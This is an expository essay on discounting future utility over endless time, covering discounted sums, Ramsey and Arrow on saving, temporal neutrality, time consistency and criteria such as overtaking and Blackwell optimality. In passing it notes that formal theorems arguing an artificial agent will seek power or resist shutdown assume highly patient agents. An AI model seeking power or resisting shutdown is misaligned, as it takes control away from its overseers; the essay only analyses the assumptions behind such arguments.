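# Summing utility over an endless future: discounting in arguments about what agents prefer in the long run

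## Utility over time, discounting and the argument in outline

Many decisions involve giving something up now for a later benefit, as when a household saves for old age or a robot stops to charge its battery. Economists and decision theorists usually analyze such decisions by giving each moment a utility, a number that measures how good the moment is for the decision-maker, and adding up the numbers. Discounting means giving later utilities less weight in that sum.

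*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae tried to explain differences in national wealth by people's willingness to save. In 1937 Paul Samuelson introduced the standard formula, which combined every motive for caring less about the future into one number, the discount rate. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest, and researchers who study planning by machines use it too.

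The discount matters most when the future has no end. If later utility counts in full, a small gain that lasts for ever seems to outweigh any one-off loss. Economists know this inference, the long-run argument, as a puzzle about saving. Similar assumptions about patience appear in formal arguments that an artificial agent will seek power, resist shutdown or cooperate. The first power-seeking theorems, for instance, assumed "infinitely farsighted" agents. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* relaxes this assumption.

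### Streams, policies and the discounted sum

We divide the future into equal time steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. A utility stream is the endless list u₀, u₁, u₂, ... of the utilities an agent receives, one for each step. The partial sum up to step T is u₀ + u₁ + ... + u_T, which is always finite.

An agent rarely chooses a stream directly. It chooses actions, and the resulting stream also depends on how the world responds. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, illustrate with an office robot that fetches coffee, tidies a laboratory and delivers mail. The state records everything relevant about the present, such as where the robot is and whether mail is waiting. The current state and the robot's action determine the probabilities of the next state, so knowing the earlier history doesn't improve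 the prediction. They also determine the reward, which is this literature's word for the utility of a single step. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Since outcomes are partly random, a policy yields a range of possible streams with a probability for each, and the agent compares policies by their expected value.

The value of a stream, on the standard formula, is its discounted sum:

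u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + ... = Σ γᵗuₜ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Economists often write it as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a rate of 1% per step gives a factor of about 0.990. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

When γ is below 1 and no step's utility exceeds some fixed size M, the sum is finite. The weights up to step T are 1 + γ + γ² + ... + γᵀ. Multiplying this by (1 − γ) cancels the middle terms and leaves 1 − γᵀ⁺¹, so the weights add up to (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). As T grows, γᵀ⁺¹ approaches 0 and the total approaches 1/(1 − γ). No stream can therefore be worth more than M/(1 − γ), a bound that *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a lemma. In one version of the office example, the robot earns 10 at each step when no mail is in the box or in its hands. With γ = 0.9, its discounted total cannot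 exceed 100, even if it acts perfectly and runs forever.

Without the limit on each step's utility, discounting might not keep the sum finite. If utility started at 1 and doubled at every step, for example, a discount factor of 0.9 would give terms of 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, and their sum would be infinite.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, which means the agent's weights have the same total as if it gave full weight to 100 steps and none to the rest. The first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total weight, so later steps still matter. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the number of steps that hold half the weight, about 69 in this case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number that hold all but a chosen share of the weight, which is 459 if that share is 1%. When γ is close to 1, the three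 measures are roughly constant multiples of one another, and 1/(1 − γ) is the easiest to work with.

### The plain sum without a discount factor

When γ is 1, every step counts in full. Anyone would prefer the stream (2, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 1, 1, ...), because it is better at every step. But the partial sums are 2, 4, 6, ... for the first stream and 1, 2, 3, ... for the second, and both sequences go to infinity. The plain sum therefore assigns both streams the same infinite total and cannot rank them. The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has no total, finite or infinite, because its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

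These points are familiar to people who work with Markov decision processes. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) refers to a "meaningless infinite value" that does not help find a best policy. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) keeps the undiscounted total but has to add an assumption, because bounding the reward per step no longer guarantees that a policy's value is well defined.

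Adding utilities without discounting works for some endless problems. Boutilier and colleagues describe tasks in which the agent is certain to reach a goal, after which it receives no further rewards or penalties, so the total stays finite. But a total can be finite only if the utilities shrink towards zero, which rules out a gain of 1 at every later step.

The same difficulty arises in ethics. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) consider the view that the vast potential scale of the future should guide present action. They observe that if the future contains infinite value, many of the theories that support this view seem to imply that no available action is better than any other. Exponential discounting would avoid that result, but would leave the view with much weaker support.

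So an "undiscounted agent" cannot simply maximise the plain sum. It needs another rule for endless streams, and several exist. For example, *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses average reward per step because the undiscounted sum is "often infinite".

### Time, risk and money

A discount factor below 1 can represent different things. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" for the preference for utility sooner rather than later. Pure time preference, in the strict sense, means giving later utility less weight only because it is later, after accounting for all uncertainty. Rae's examples show how easily this preference can be confused with uncertainty. He observed that sailors and soldiers spend freely, while people in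 safe occupations and healthy countries are frugal. A sailor may care about next year as much as anyone does, and spend freely only because he doubts he will live to see it.

An agent that gives equal weight to every step it reaches can still have a discounted sum as its expected total utility. Suppose a process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, as a robot might break down. The chance that it is still running at step t is γᵗ, so that step contributes γᵗuₜ to the expected total, and adding up the steps gives the discounted sum. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) offers this reading of γ alongside one in terms of interest on rewards. When γ is the probability of surviving each step, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the expected number of steps before the process stops.

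The two readings have different implications once the agent can affect the risk. A robot with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step will run for 100 steps on average, and a repair that halves the chance raises that to 200. If an agent's factor of 0.99 is pure time preference, no repair will change how it weighs the later steps.

Money needs separate treatment. A sum of money received early can earn interest, which is a good reason to prefer it early, but nobody can put utility in a bank. Extra money also does less for people who are already rich. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, uses a standard formula that keeps these matters apart:

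rate of discount = ρ + θg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Arrow very tentatively puts ρ at about 1% a year. With θ = 1.5 and growth of 1.2%, the discount rate for goods is 2.8%. If ρ is zero, the rate is still 1.8%. A planner who gives all generations' utility equal weight will therefore still discount later generations' consumption, and we cannot tell from market interest rates alone whether anyone has a pure time preference. The long-run argument concerns utility, with growth and risk already accounted for.

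### The long-run argument

With these distinctions in place, the argument has three premises.

1. Utility is additive over time steps: the value of a stream is the sum of what each step contributes.
2. The future is endless.
3. All steps weigh the same, so γ = 1.

Conclusion: any finite cost is worth paying for a lasting gain.

A gain is "lasting" in the sense needed here if, from some point on, it stays above some fixed positive amount at every step. A gain of 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on never ends, but it adds up to only 2, so an agent that gives up 3 to get it ends up worse off. Suppose instead that an agent loses C at step 0 and gains at least g at every step from step 1 on, where g is positive. By step T it has gained at least gT, so it is ahead once T exceeds C/g, and its lead then grows without limit. Because the future is endless, a larger initial loss only delays the point at which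 the agent pulls ahead.

The argument depends on each of its premises. If only N steps follow the initial loss, a gain of g per step is worth gN, which does not make up for a larger loss. If γ is below 1, the gain makes up for a loss of at most gγ/(1 − γ). Without additivity, an agent that judges a stream by its worst step may refuse the trade outright, since the initial loss can create a step worse than any other. Frederick and colleagues point out that adding up utilities rules out any preference for a steady life over a turbulent one with the same discounted total. The standard model also assumes that what a person consumes in one period does not affect the value of consumption in another. Samuelson doubted this, writing that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he trades wine against milk today.

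Modellers can often restore additivity by adding information to the state. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not leave mail undelivered for more than ten minutes. The value of that goal is not a sum over steps if the state records only whether mail is present, but it can be if the state also records how long the mail has waited. The added information makes the model larger and clumsier. Additivity therefore depends partly on how the problem is described, whereas the weight given to a later step is a fact about the agent's preferences. This makes equal weighting the premise that most needs defending, and raises the question of whether it already contains the conclusion.

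### Paying 100 for one more per step

Suppose an agent can give up 100 units of utility now to gain 1 extra unit at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the gain is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ), and the agent accepts only if this exceeds 100. That requires γ above 100/101, or about 0.990, which corresponds to a discount rate below 1% per step.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Value of the gain | Value minus the cost of 100 | Step by which the gain covers the cost |
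|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | −91 | never |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | −1 | never |
| 0.995 | 200 | 199 | +99 | 140 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | +899 | 106 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | 100 |

The most that a discounting agent will give up is its effective horizon minus one. For it to give up a million units, γ would have to exceed roughly 0.999999. For every amount, there is some discount factor below 1 at which the agent would give it up, but no single discount factor below 1 is enough for all amounts. The limit disappears only at γ = 1.

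Even there, the plain sum is a poor guide. Suppose the agent would otherwise get 0 at every step. The purchase turns that stream into (−100, 1, 1, 1, ...), whose total is infinite, so the agent accepts. But (−1,000,000, 1, 1, 1, ...) also has an infinite total, so an agent that compares only totals has no reason to prefer the smaller initial loss. If the agent would otherwise get 1 at every step, both options have infinite totals and the plain sum does not favour the purchase. The purchase looks right in both cases because of the step-by-step difference between the two streams, which is −100 followed by 1 at every later step. The partial sums of this difference become positive at step 101 and keep rising. The claim that an undiscounted agent accepts however large the initial loss therefore relies on a rule for comparing differences, which the three premises do not supply.

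Arrow works through the same trade with generations in place of steps. He imagines an economy that lives on a constant flow of perishable goods, with one investment opportunity that only the first generation can use. Each unit that generation gives up yields a small return forever. Without time preference, any such sacrifice is good, because the loss is finite and infinitely many generations gain. Arrow adds that if utility falls steeply enough as consumption nears zero, we cannot say that the first generation should give up everything. Still, for any investment short of its whole income, a larger one would be better.

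Arrow finds this unacceptable and concludes that the rate of pure time preference must be positive. He admits that the example is artificial, so he also considers the case in which every generation can invest on the same terms. With θ at 1.5 and no time preference, the best policy is to save two-thirds of income. Arrow also calls that an "incredible and unacceptable strain", but it is much less than saving nearly everything, and he reaches it without discounting. In this version consumption keeps growing and each further unit adds less utility than the one before, so the gain from an extra sacrifice today shrinks towards zero and is no longer lasting in the sense that the long-run argument requires.

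## Whether a rational agent must give every time the same weight

Arrow gave up equal weights because they would require people to save too much. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had met the same difficulty nearly seventy years earlier but kept equal weights. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), he worked out how much of its income a nation should save if later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He still called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination".

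Ramsey was writing about a community that goes on forever, where the people who save are mostly not the people who benefit, whereas the long-run argument is about a single agent and its own utility. Equal weights are only an assumption about that agent unless we can say why any rational agent must have them, and a duty of fairness between generations may not explain that.

### Fairness between generations

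The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people make both the unfair mistake and the irrational one. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he called the government a trustee for unborn generations and said it should protect the future from our "irrational discounting" and from our preference for ourselves over our descendants. That preference is unfair to our descendants, but irrational discounting would be a fault even in a hermit who had none.

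In *Discounting the Future*, Broome considers only plans made for the public, particularly by governments, and not the plans people make for themselves. He reports that many philosophers cannot see how a date alone could change the value of a good, and that they regard discounting as unjustly promoting our own interests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, compares discounting to racial discrimination. He accepts interest rates and allowances for risk, but objects to the idea that a family's clean water matters 5% less because the family needs it a year later. Compounded annually, that rate implies that sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century from now. It also implies that one victim in the year 1600 would count for more than a billion people today. Yudkowsky suspects that discounting seems acceptable to us only because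 it favors us.

These arguments are strong when the earlier and later people are different individuals. The later people bear a burden they did not choose, and discounting gives their interests less weight only because they live later.

### Impartiality within one life

Philosophers have made a similar claim about a single person. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, an undated philosophical manuscript, traces the idea from Spinoza to the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It quotes John Rawls, who followed Sidgwick in holding that "rationality implies an impartial concern for all parts of our life". The economist Jevons, quoted in Ainslie's *Specious Reward* (1975), held that a person who wanted the most benefit from life would, after allowing for uncertainty, let future pleasures and pains act "with the same force as if they were present".

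The argument for temporal neutrality, or giving every time the same weight, is that a toothache next year will hurt as much as a toothache today. Someone who accepts two hours of pain next year to avoid one hour now will suffer more pain over their life, and their only reason for the trade is that the pain comes later. Someone who is temporally neutral can still care less about benefits that may never arrive, or that they will be too old to enjoy.

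Derek Parfit raised the best-known objection to the view that a rational agent must give every time the same weight. Most of us would rather have a long, painful operation behind us than a short one ahead of us, even though the long one means more pain over our whole life. If that preference is reasonable, timing sometimes matters in its own right. Someone who holds the view strictly can answer that this preference is a mistake too, and its defenders have struggled to justify it. But Parfit's cases concern the past, which no decision can change. Someone could accept them and still think it irrational to care less about next year than about tomorrow.

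Another kind of preference counts more directly against equal weights. A person may prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over one that goes from riches to rags, even if both contain the same total enjoyment. Such a person gives later years extra weight at every point in life, so the preference can't be criticised as impulsive favouring of the present. David Brink, who defends neutrality, allows such preferences. In his version, a good's place in time matters only through what it contributes to the value of the whole life, which doesn't imply that every year has the same weight.

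### From fairness to rationality

The argument from fairness does not directly apply to a single life. If I enjoy myself now and suffer for it in ten years, no one else has a complaint against me, and I may have accepted the suffering with full knowledge.

One way to restore the complaint is to treat me now and me in ten years as separate people. Pigou came close to this when he pointed out that a man who would rather consume this year than next will again prefer the current year when next year comes, so the two preferences balance. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) turn this into a theory of policy by treating each person as a series of selves, one for each period. They call letting the present self decide alone a "dictatorship of the present", and argue that a benevolent planner should weigh the preferences of all the selves.

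Even fairness among selves doesn't generally lead to equal weights. Suppose a person lives for two steps, with utilities u₀ and u₁. The first self discounts the second step by 0.9 and so values the life at u₀ + 0.9u₁. The second self doesn't care about the past and so values the life at u₁. If a planner gives both selves an equal say, the total is u₀ + 1.9u₁, so the later step counts almost twice as much as the earlier one. The weights would be equal here only if the second self discounted the past at the same rate as the first discounts the future. Caplin and Leahy find that the planner's discount rate is negative for many assumptions about the selves.

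If an agent is a series of selves, then neglecting its later selves is unfair to them, just as a selfish person is unfair to others. But selfishness may be wrong without being irrational. To show that any rational agent must give every time in its future the same weight, an argument therefore needs a premise about rationality itself, such as Rawls's claim that a moment's being earlier or later is never in itself a reason to care about it more or less.

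### The Humean reply

David Hume denied that reason can supply such a premise. In his example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On the Humean view, a set of preferences can be irrational if they conflict with one another, but a single basic preference cannot be. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has a basic preference for getting good things sooner, so on this view the preference is not irrational.

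Much of economics works on this assumption. Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, whom Caplin and Leahy quote as speaking for the profession, saw no reason to accept people's preferences about current goods but disregard their revealed preferences about time. Several philosophers have also resisted the idea that rationality requires us to discount in a particular way. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* lists Arif Ahmed, Craig Callender and Richard Pettigrew among those who challenge the rational standard of exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies utility by the same factor. But it also notes that few if any philosophers defend giving extra weight to an outcome merely because it is present or near. The case for permitting discounting rests more on the lack of an argument against it than on arguments in its favor.

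Neutralists reply that preferring a lesser good requires a reason, and that its coming sooner isn't one. Humeans answer that basic preferences never rest on further reasons. Neither side can show that the other's position is inconsistent. Neutralists have the more attractive account of prudence, but it concerns what a person ought to care about. The long-run argument concerns what an agent will do given what it already cares about, so the relevant question is whether consistency alone can determine how much weight the agent gives each time.

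### Plans that an agent will keep

The strongest consistency requirement in this area is time consistency. It requires that if an agent makes the best plan it can now and later learns nothing new, the rest of the plan is still best when the time comes. Lattimore and Hutter give a familiar example of a failure. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather take the $100 at once than wait a day for the $110.

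Hyperbolic discounting can produce this pattern. Suppose each sum's utility equals its dollar amount, and the agent gives a utility d days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2d). From day 0, the $100 on day 30 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 on day 31 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7, so the agent takes the $100.

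In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) proved which discount functions avoid such reversals when weights depend on how far a date lies from the present. In 1956, an agent compares 1957 with 1958 using the weights for delays of one and two years. In 1957, it compares them using the weights for delays of zero and one. For the agent always to stick to its plan, the two comparisons must agree, and so must the corresponding comparisons at every other distance. Each extra year of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, which gives the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. That number can be 1, so equal weights also avoid reversals.

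Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that if people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. He therefore assumed a constant rate when he studied discounting, although he thought the right rate was zero.

An agent whose plans reverse can be exploited. On day 0 it would pay a small fee to exchange a claim on the $100 for a claim on the $110, and on day 30 it would pay another fee to change back, leaving it with what it started with, less the fees. The reversal harms an agent only if it fails to foresee its own behaviour, or if someone is waiting to profit from it. An agent that knows it will change back can refuse to pay the first fee. Strotz found "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict with oneself, provided the agent takes it into account. The agent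 can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast, or choose the best plan that it will actually carry out.

### Goetz and the worthless far future

If reason does require exponential discounting, the consequences for the far future are severe. Goetz sets them out in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He imagines a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and gets utility from every star it has reached. At first the number of stars within its reach grows roughly with the square of time. Goetz takes his discount rate from the return on investment, which he says roughly doubles money every ten years, so utility counts half as much after ten years, a quarter as much after twenty, and so on. Year t then contributes an amount proportional to

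t² × 2^(−t/10)

Between year 10 and year 100, the square of time grows by a factor of 100, but the weight falls by a factor of 512. Between year 100 and year 1,000, the square grows by the same factor, while the weight falls by a factor of about 10²⁷. No expansion through ordinary space is fast enough to offset this decline.

Goetz reports that everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3% of the total value, but on his own formula the first ten years hold 3.3% and the later years hold 96.7%. His conclusion about the far future still holds, because half of the value falls within about 39 years, some 3.1% lies beyond year 100 and only about 0.01% lies beyond year 200, while the civilisation would need 50,000 years to reach the edge of the galaxy. In a second calculation, Goetz supposes that technology makes subjective time pass a hundred times faster. In that case, everything after the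 first ten years does make up only a tiny share of the total, about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

Goetz takes the result as a reason to hesitate before giving a rational maximiser control of the universe, though he concedes that an agent that does care about the far future might neglect the present. He also allows that the calculation would change if utility could grow exponentially for ever. But he refuses to avoid the result by choosing another discount function, because he thinks exponential discounting is the only consistent kind.

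Two steps in the argument fail. Even if consistency requires a constant discount rate, that rate can be zero, and then Goetz's far future is worth at least as much as the present. Goetz takes his positive rate from investment returns, but people can demand a return on money without caring less about later utility.

The other mistake concerns the proof of consistency. As one reader replied under the post, the proof covers only agents that weight a time by how far it is from the present. Strotz had made the same point. He gave two reasons he might give extra weight to champagne on his birthday: the day is near, or it is his birthday. If only the calendar date matters, the weight does not change as the day approaches, and the agent has no reason to revise its plan.

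### Weights that belong to dates

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the general condition. They let an agent use a different list of weights at every step. Write wₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives to step t when it stands at step k. The agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ w₀(t) for every t from k onwards

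Each later list of weights must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the first. Rescaling all the weights by the same positive number does not change how the agent ranks plans, so an agent that meets this condition keeps its plans. To show that the condition is also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent choosing between a reward at one step and a different reward at another. The old and new weights lead to the same choice for all reward sizes only if the ratio between the two steps' weights is the same in both lists. Applying this to every pair of steps gives the formula.

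Strotz's result follows if the weights also slide forward with the present, so that w₁(t) = w₀(t − 1). Combined with the consistency condition w₁(t) = α₁w₀(t), this makes each weight in the original list a fixed multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting. Without sliding, many other agents are consistent. One such agent cares fully about every step up to step 99 and not at all about anything later. It never has a reason to change its mind, because it always weighs the remaining steps against one another as it did at the start. At step 40, for example, it still cares equally about the 60 steps left through step 99.

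Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always cares about only the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, or wait for 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It decides to wait one step for the 2/3. When that step arrives, the 3/4 is only one step away, so it decides to wait again. It waits for ever and collects nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per step would wait for the 3/4 and take it, because the next reward, 4/5, is not worth another step of delay.

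We can test Goetz's conclusion with a different consistent agent, one that gives each year t the fixed weight 1/(t + 1)² and never restarts the count of years. These weights also fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the growth in the number of stars cancels the fall, so nearly all of the value lies beyond the first century. Consistency alone therefore doesn't make the far future negligible.

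However, this agent's patience depends on the date, with year 0 as a special starting point. At year 0 it gives the next year only a quarter of the current year's weight, but at year 99 it gives the next year 98% of the current year's weight. Someone who thinks a mere date shouldn't matter will object to this, and the objection leads back to temporal neutrality.

### Deriving exponential discounting from neutrality

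*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses that objection to argue for exponential discounting. It begins by distinguishing two senses of "when" an event happens: its position relative to now, as past, present or future, which changes as time passes, and its calendar date, which stays the same. What the manuscript calls tensed neutrality requires that an agent's ranking of dated outcomes not change merely because the present has moved. Tenseless neutrality requires that the calendar date itself not matter.

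Each form of neutrality yields a condition on preferences between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. The conditions differ in what moves.

| Condition | Dates of the two rewards | Date on which the agent compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, from tensed neutrality | stay the same | moves |
| Invariance, from tenseless neutrality | move | moves by the same amount |
| Stationarity, which follows from both | move | stays the same |

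Invariance and consistency together imply stationarity for single rewards. Suppose that on day 0 an agent would rather have $100 at once than $110 on day 1. By invariance, on day 30 it would rather have $100 at once than $110 on day 31. By consistency, it must have the same preference between those dated sums when it looks ahead from day 0. So adding 30 days to both delays, which puts the same opening steps in front of both options, has not changed its ranking. With the ordinary axioms of utility theory, stationarity leads to an exponential discount function, a result that economists such as Tjalling Koopmans had developed in the 1960s.

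The derivation fills a gap in a common defense of stationarity, which is that anyone who violates it will reverse their choices. A person can violate stationarity at a single moment, before any reversal could occur. Someone who says today that they would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if the choice were a month away, has not yet reversed anything. They will do so only if they also satisfy invariance. The manuscript cites experiments in which a substantial number of people violated invariance.

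Invariance is hard to defend as it stands, because dates do matter to people, who have birthdays and expect to die. One response is to set aside everything that happens on a date and keep only the pure preference for the date itself, but according to the manuscript, it is doubtful that anyone can separate the two. A better response, according to the manuscript, is Katie Steele's proposal to count what happens on a date as part of the utility, so that the agent gets one amount of utility from birthday champagne and another from ordinary champagne. This saves Invariance, but the condition would then exclude very little, because an agent that cares about nothing after step 99 could be redescribed as one that doesn't discount and simply gets no utility after that step.

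Requiring consistency over time is also problematic because tastes change. A person who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee has done nothing irrational. The manuscript suggests that exponential discounting may be a rational standard only for agents whose preferences are stable. This would seriously limit how the standard applies to people, but it would matter less in an argument where the agent is already assumed to have a fixed utility function.

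Even if both neutrality conditions hold, they leave the discount rate open. An agent can satisfy them with γ = 0.9, with γ = 1, or even with γ above 1, which would make later utility count for more. The conditions forbid the agent to care about which moment is now or about the calendar date, but they let it care about the delay between one reward and another. Rawls's statement that being earlier or later is no reason to give something more or less weight would rule out caring about the delay as well.

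The manuscript proposes a stricter neutrality that would require a discount rate of zero. In its example, an agent that prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it comes in a hundred years and the blue one comes today. The formal condition is weaker. It requires only that the agent rank the two cars the same way whenever both arrive on the same date, whatever that date is. An agent with γ = 0.9 meets this condition, because the delay reduces the value of both cars by the same factor. The condition excludes discounting only if the cars may arrive on different dates, and then it comes close to simply assuming that γ = 1.

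Caplin and Leahy's work suggests a less direct argument for a zero discount rate. Time consistency concerns only the future, but an agent that ranks whole lives the same way at every point in time must also keep its old weights for what has already happened. If such an agent discounts the future, it must care more about the past than about the present. With an annual discount factor γ of 0.95, a thirty-year-old would have to give an apple eaten at age three about four times the weight of an apple today. Caplin and Leahy find this hard to accept and conclude that people's preferences change over time. An agent with γ = 1 avoids the problem because it gives every apple the same weight. But an agent with γ = 0.95 suffers regret at most, since it can no longer act on its view of the past.

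The derivation's author suspects that a Humean can require a constant discount rate but not a rate of zero, and that anyone who wants to require zero must accept that reason can criticise a preference on its own. A Humean agent with γ = 0.99 can keep every plan it makes and give no weight to the calendar date, yet still refuse to give up 100 units of utility for a gain of 1 at every later step.

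## Comparing endless streams without a discount factor

An agent with γ = 1 gives every step the same weight, but it still needs a way to compare streams whose totals are infinite. Paying 100 units now for 1 more at every later step looked worthwhile only because of the step-by-step difference between the two streams. Several criteria build on that difference. For two streams u and v, let

D_T = (u₀ − v₀) + (u₁ − v₁) + ... + (u_T − v_T)

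This is u's lead over v by step T, and it is negative when u is behind. Each lead is finite even if both streams have infinite totals. When outcomes are random, uₜ is the expected utility at step t, so comparing two policies means comparing two streams of expected utilities.

### Four criteria

The leads D₀, D₁, D₂, ... may not converge, so the definitions use the lower limit (lim inf), which is roughly the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to. The lower limit of 3, 1, 3, 1, ... is 1, and a sequence that rises without bound has an infinite lower limit. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, compares four criteria. Under each criterion, u is at least as good as v when its condition in the table holds.

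| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average | lim inf D_T/(T + 1) ≥ 0 as T grows |
| Overtaking | lim inf D_T ≥ 0 as T grows |
| Average overtaking | lim inf (D₀ + D₁ + ... + D_T)/(T + 1) ≥ 0 as T grows |
| Limit-discounted, or 1-optimality | lim inf Σ γᵗ(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 as γ rises to 1 |

If the condition holds for u against v but not for v against u, u is strictly better than v. If it holds in neither direction, the criterion cannot rank the pair.

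The average criterion compares long-run utility per step, while overtaking compares partial sums to see whether one stream's eventually stay ahead of the other's. Average overtaking, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, averages the differences between the partial sums so far, which smooths out a difference that keeps changing sign. The limit-discounted criterion goes back to David Blackwell's work of 1962. It discounts the differences in utility at each step by some γ below 1, which keeps their sum finite, and then lets γ approach 1, so that the weights of any two given steps become equal in the limit.

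All four criteria support the long-run argument. In the trade of 100 for 1 more per step, the lead at step T is T − 100. The lead per step approaches 1 as T grows. The lead grows without limit, and so does the average of the leads, T/2 − 100. The discounted sum, γ/(1 − γ) − 100, also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The same holds for any finite cost and any lasting gain, so any of the four criteria can serve as the rule for comparing differences that the argument was missing.

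The criteria disagree about one-off gains and losses. Suppose an agent could get the same lasting gain by giving up either 100 or 1,000,000 units of utility at the start. Giving up 100 leaves its running total 999,900 higher at every step. Overtaking, average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion all rank that option higher, but the average criterion ranks the two equally, because a fixed difference divided by an ever larger number of steps goes to zero. An agent that cares only about its long-run average therefore has no reason to avoid a finite loss, even one that brings no gain.

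Overtaking has two slightly different definitions. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, use the name only for a stricter condition, which requires that the lead never be negative after some point. They call the version in the table "catching-up". The two conditions rank the stream (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) differently against the same stream delayed by one step, (0, ½, ¼, ...). Both add up to 1, but the original's running total is always ahead, so it is better under the stricter condition. Under the version in the table, the two are equal because the lead shrinks to zero.

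### A choice between two cycles

Jonsson adapts an example from Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller in which the criteria come apart. The agent makes one choice at the start. One action pays 2 and the other pays c. After that, the process alternates forever between two states, whatever the agent does, and pays 0 and 2 in turn. The 2 is followed by a 0, and the c is followed by a 2, so the agent chooses between

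u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...)

v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)

The stream v is u delayed by one step, with c as its first term. The leads are 2 − c, −c, 2 − c, −c, and so on.

These leads are bounded, so they go to zero when divided by a growing number of steps. The streams are therefore equally good under the average criterion, whatever the value of c, and the agent can turn down a million units at the first step without making a mistake by this criterion.

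Overtaking cannot rank the streams when c lies between 0 and 2, because the lead keeps switching between positive and negative. If an optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy, this agent has no optimal policy. Some studies of economic growth use a weaker definition, in which a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. Both actions are then optimal, so the agent cannot use the criterion to choose between them.

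Under average overtaking, half of the leads are 2 − c and half are −c, so their average approaches 1 − c. The limit-discounted criterion gives the same answer by another route. The differences between the streams are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2, ..., and their discounted sum is

2 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + ... − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c

As γ approaches 1, this also approaches 1 − c. Both criteria therefore rank u strictly above v exactly when c is below 1.

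| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | equal | equal | equal | equal |
| Overtaking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | v |
| Average overtaking | u | equal | v | v |
| Limit-discounted | u | equal | v | v |
| Blackwell optimality | u | u | v | v |

### Blackwell optimality

The last row of the table differs from the limit-discounted row only at c = 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal at every discount factor γ strictly between that threshold and 1. A 1-optimal policy may fall short of the best discounted value at every γ below 1, as long as the shortfall goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

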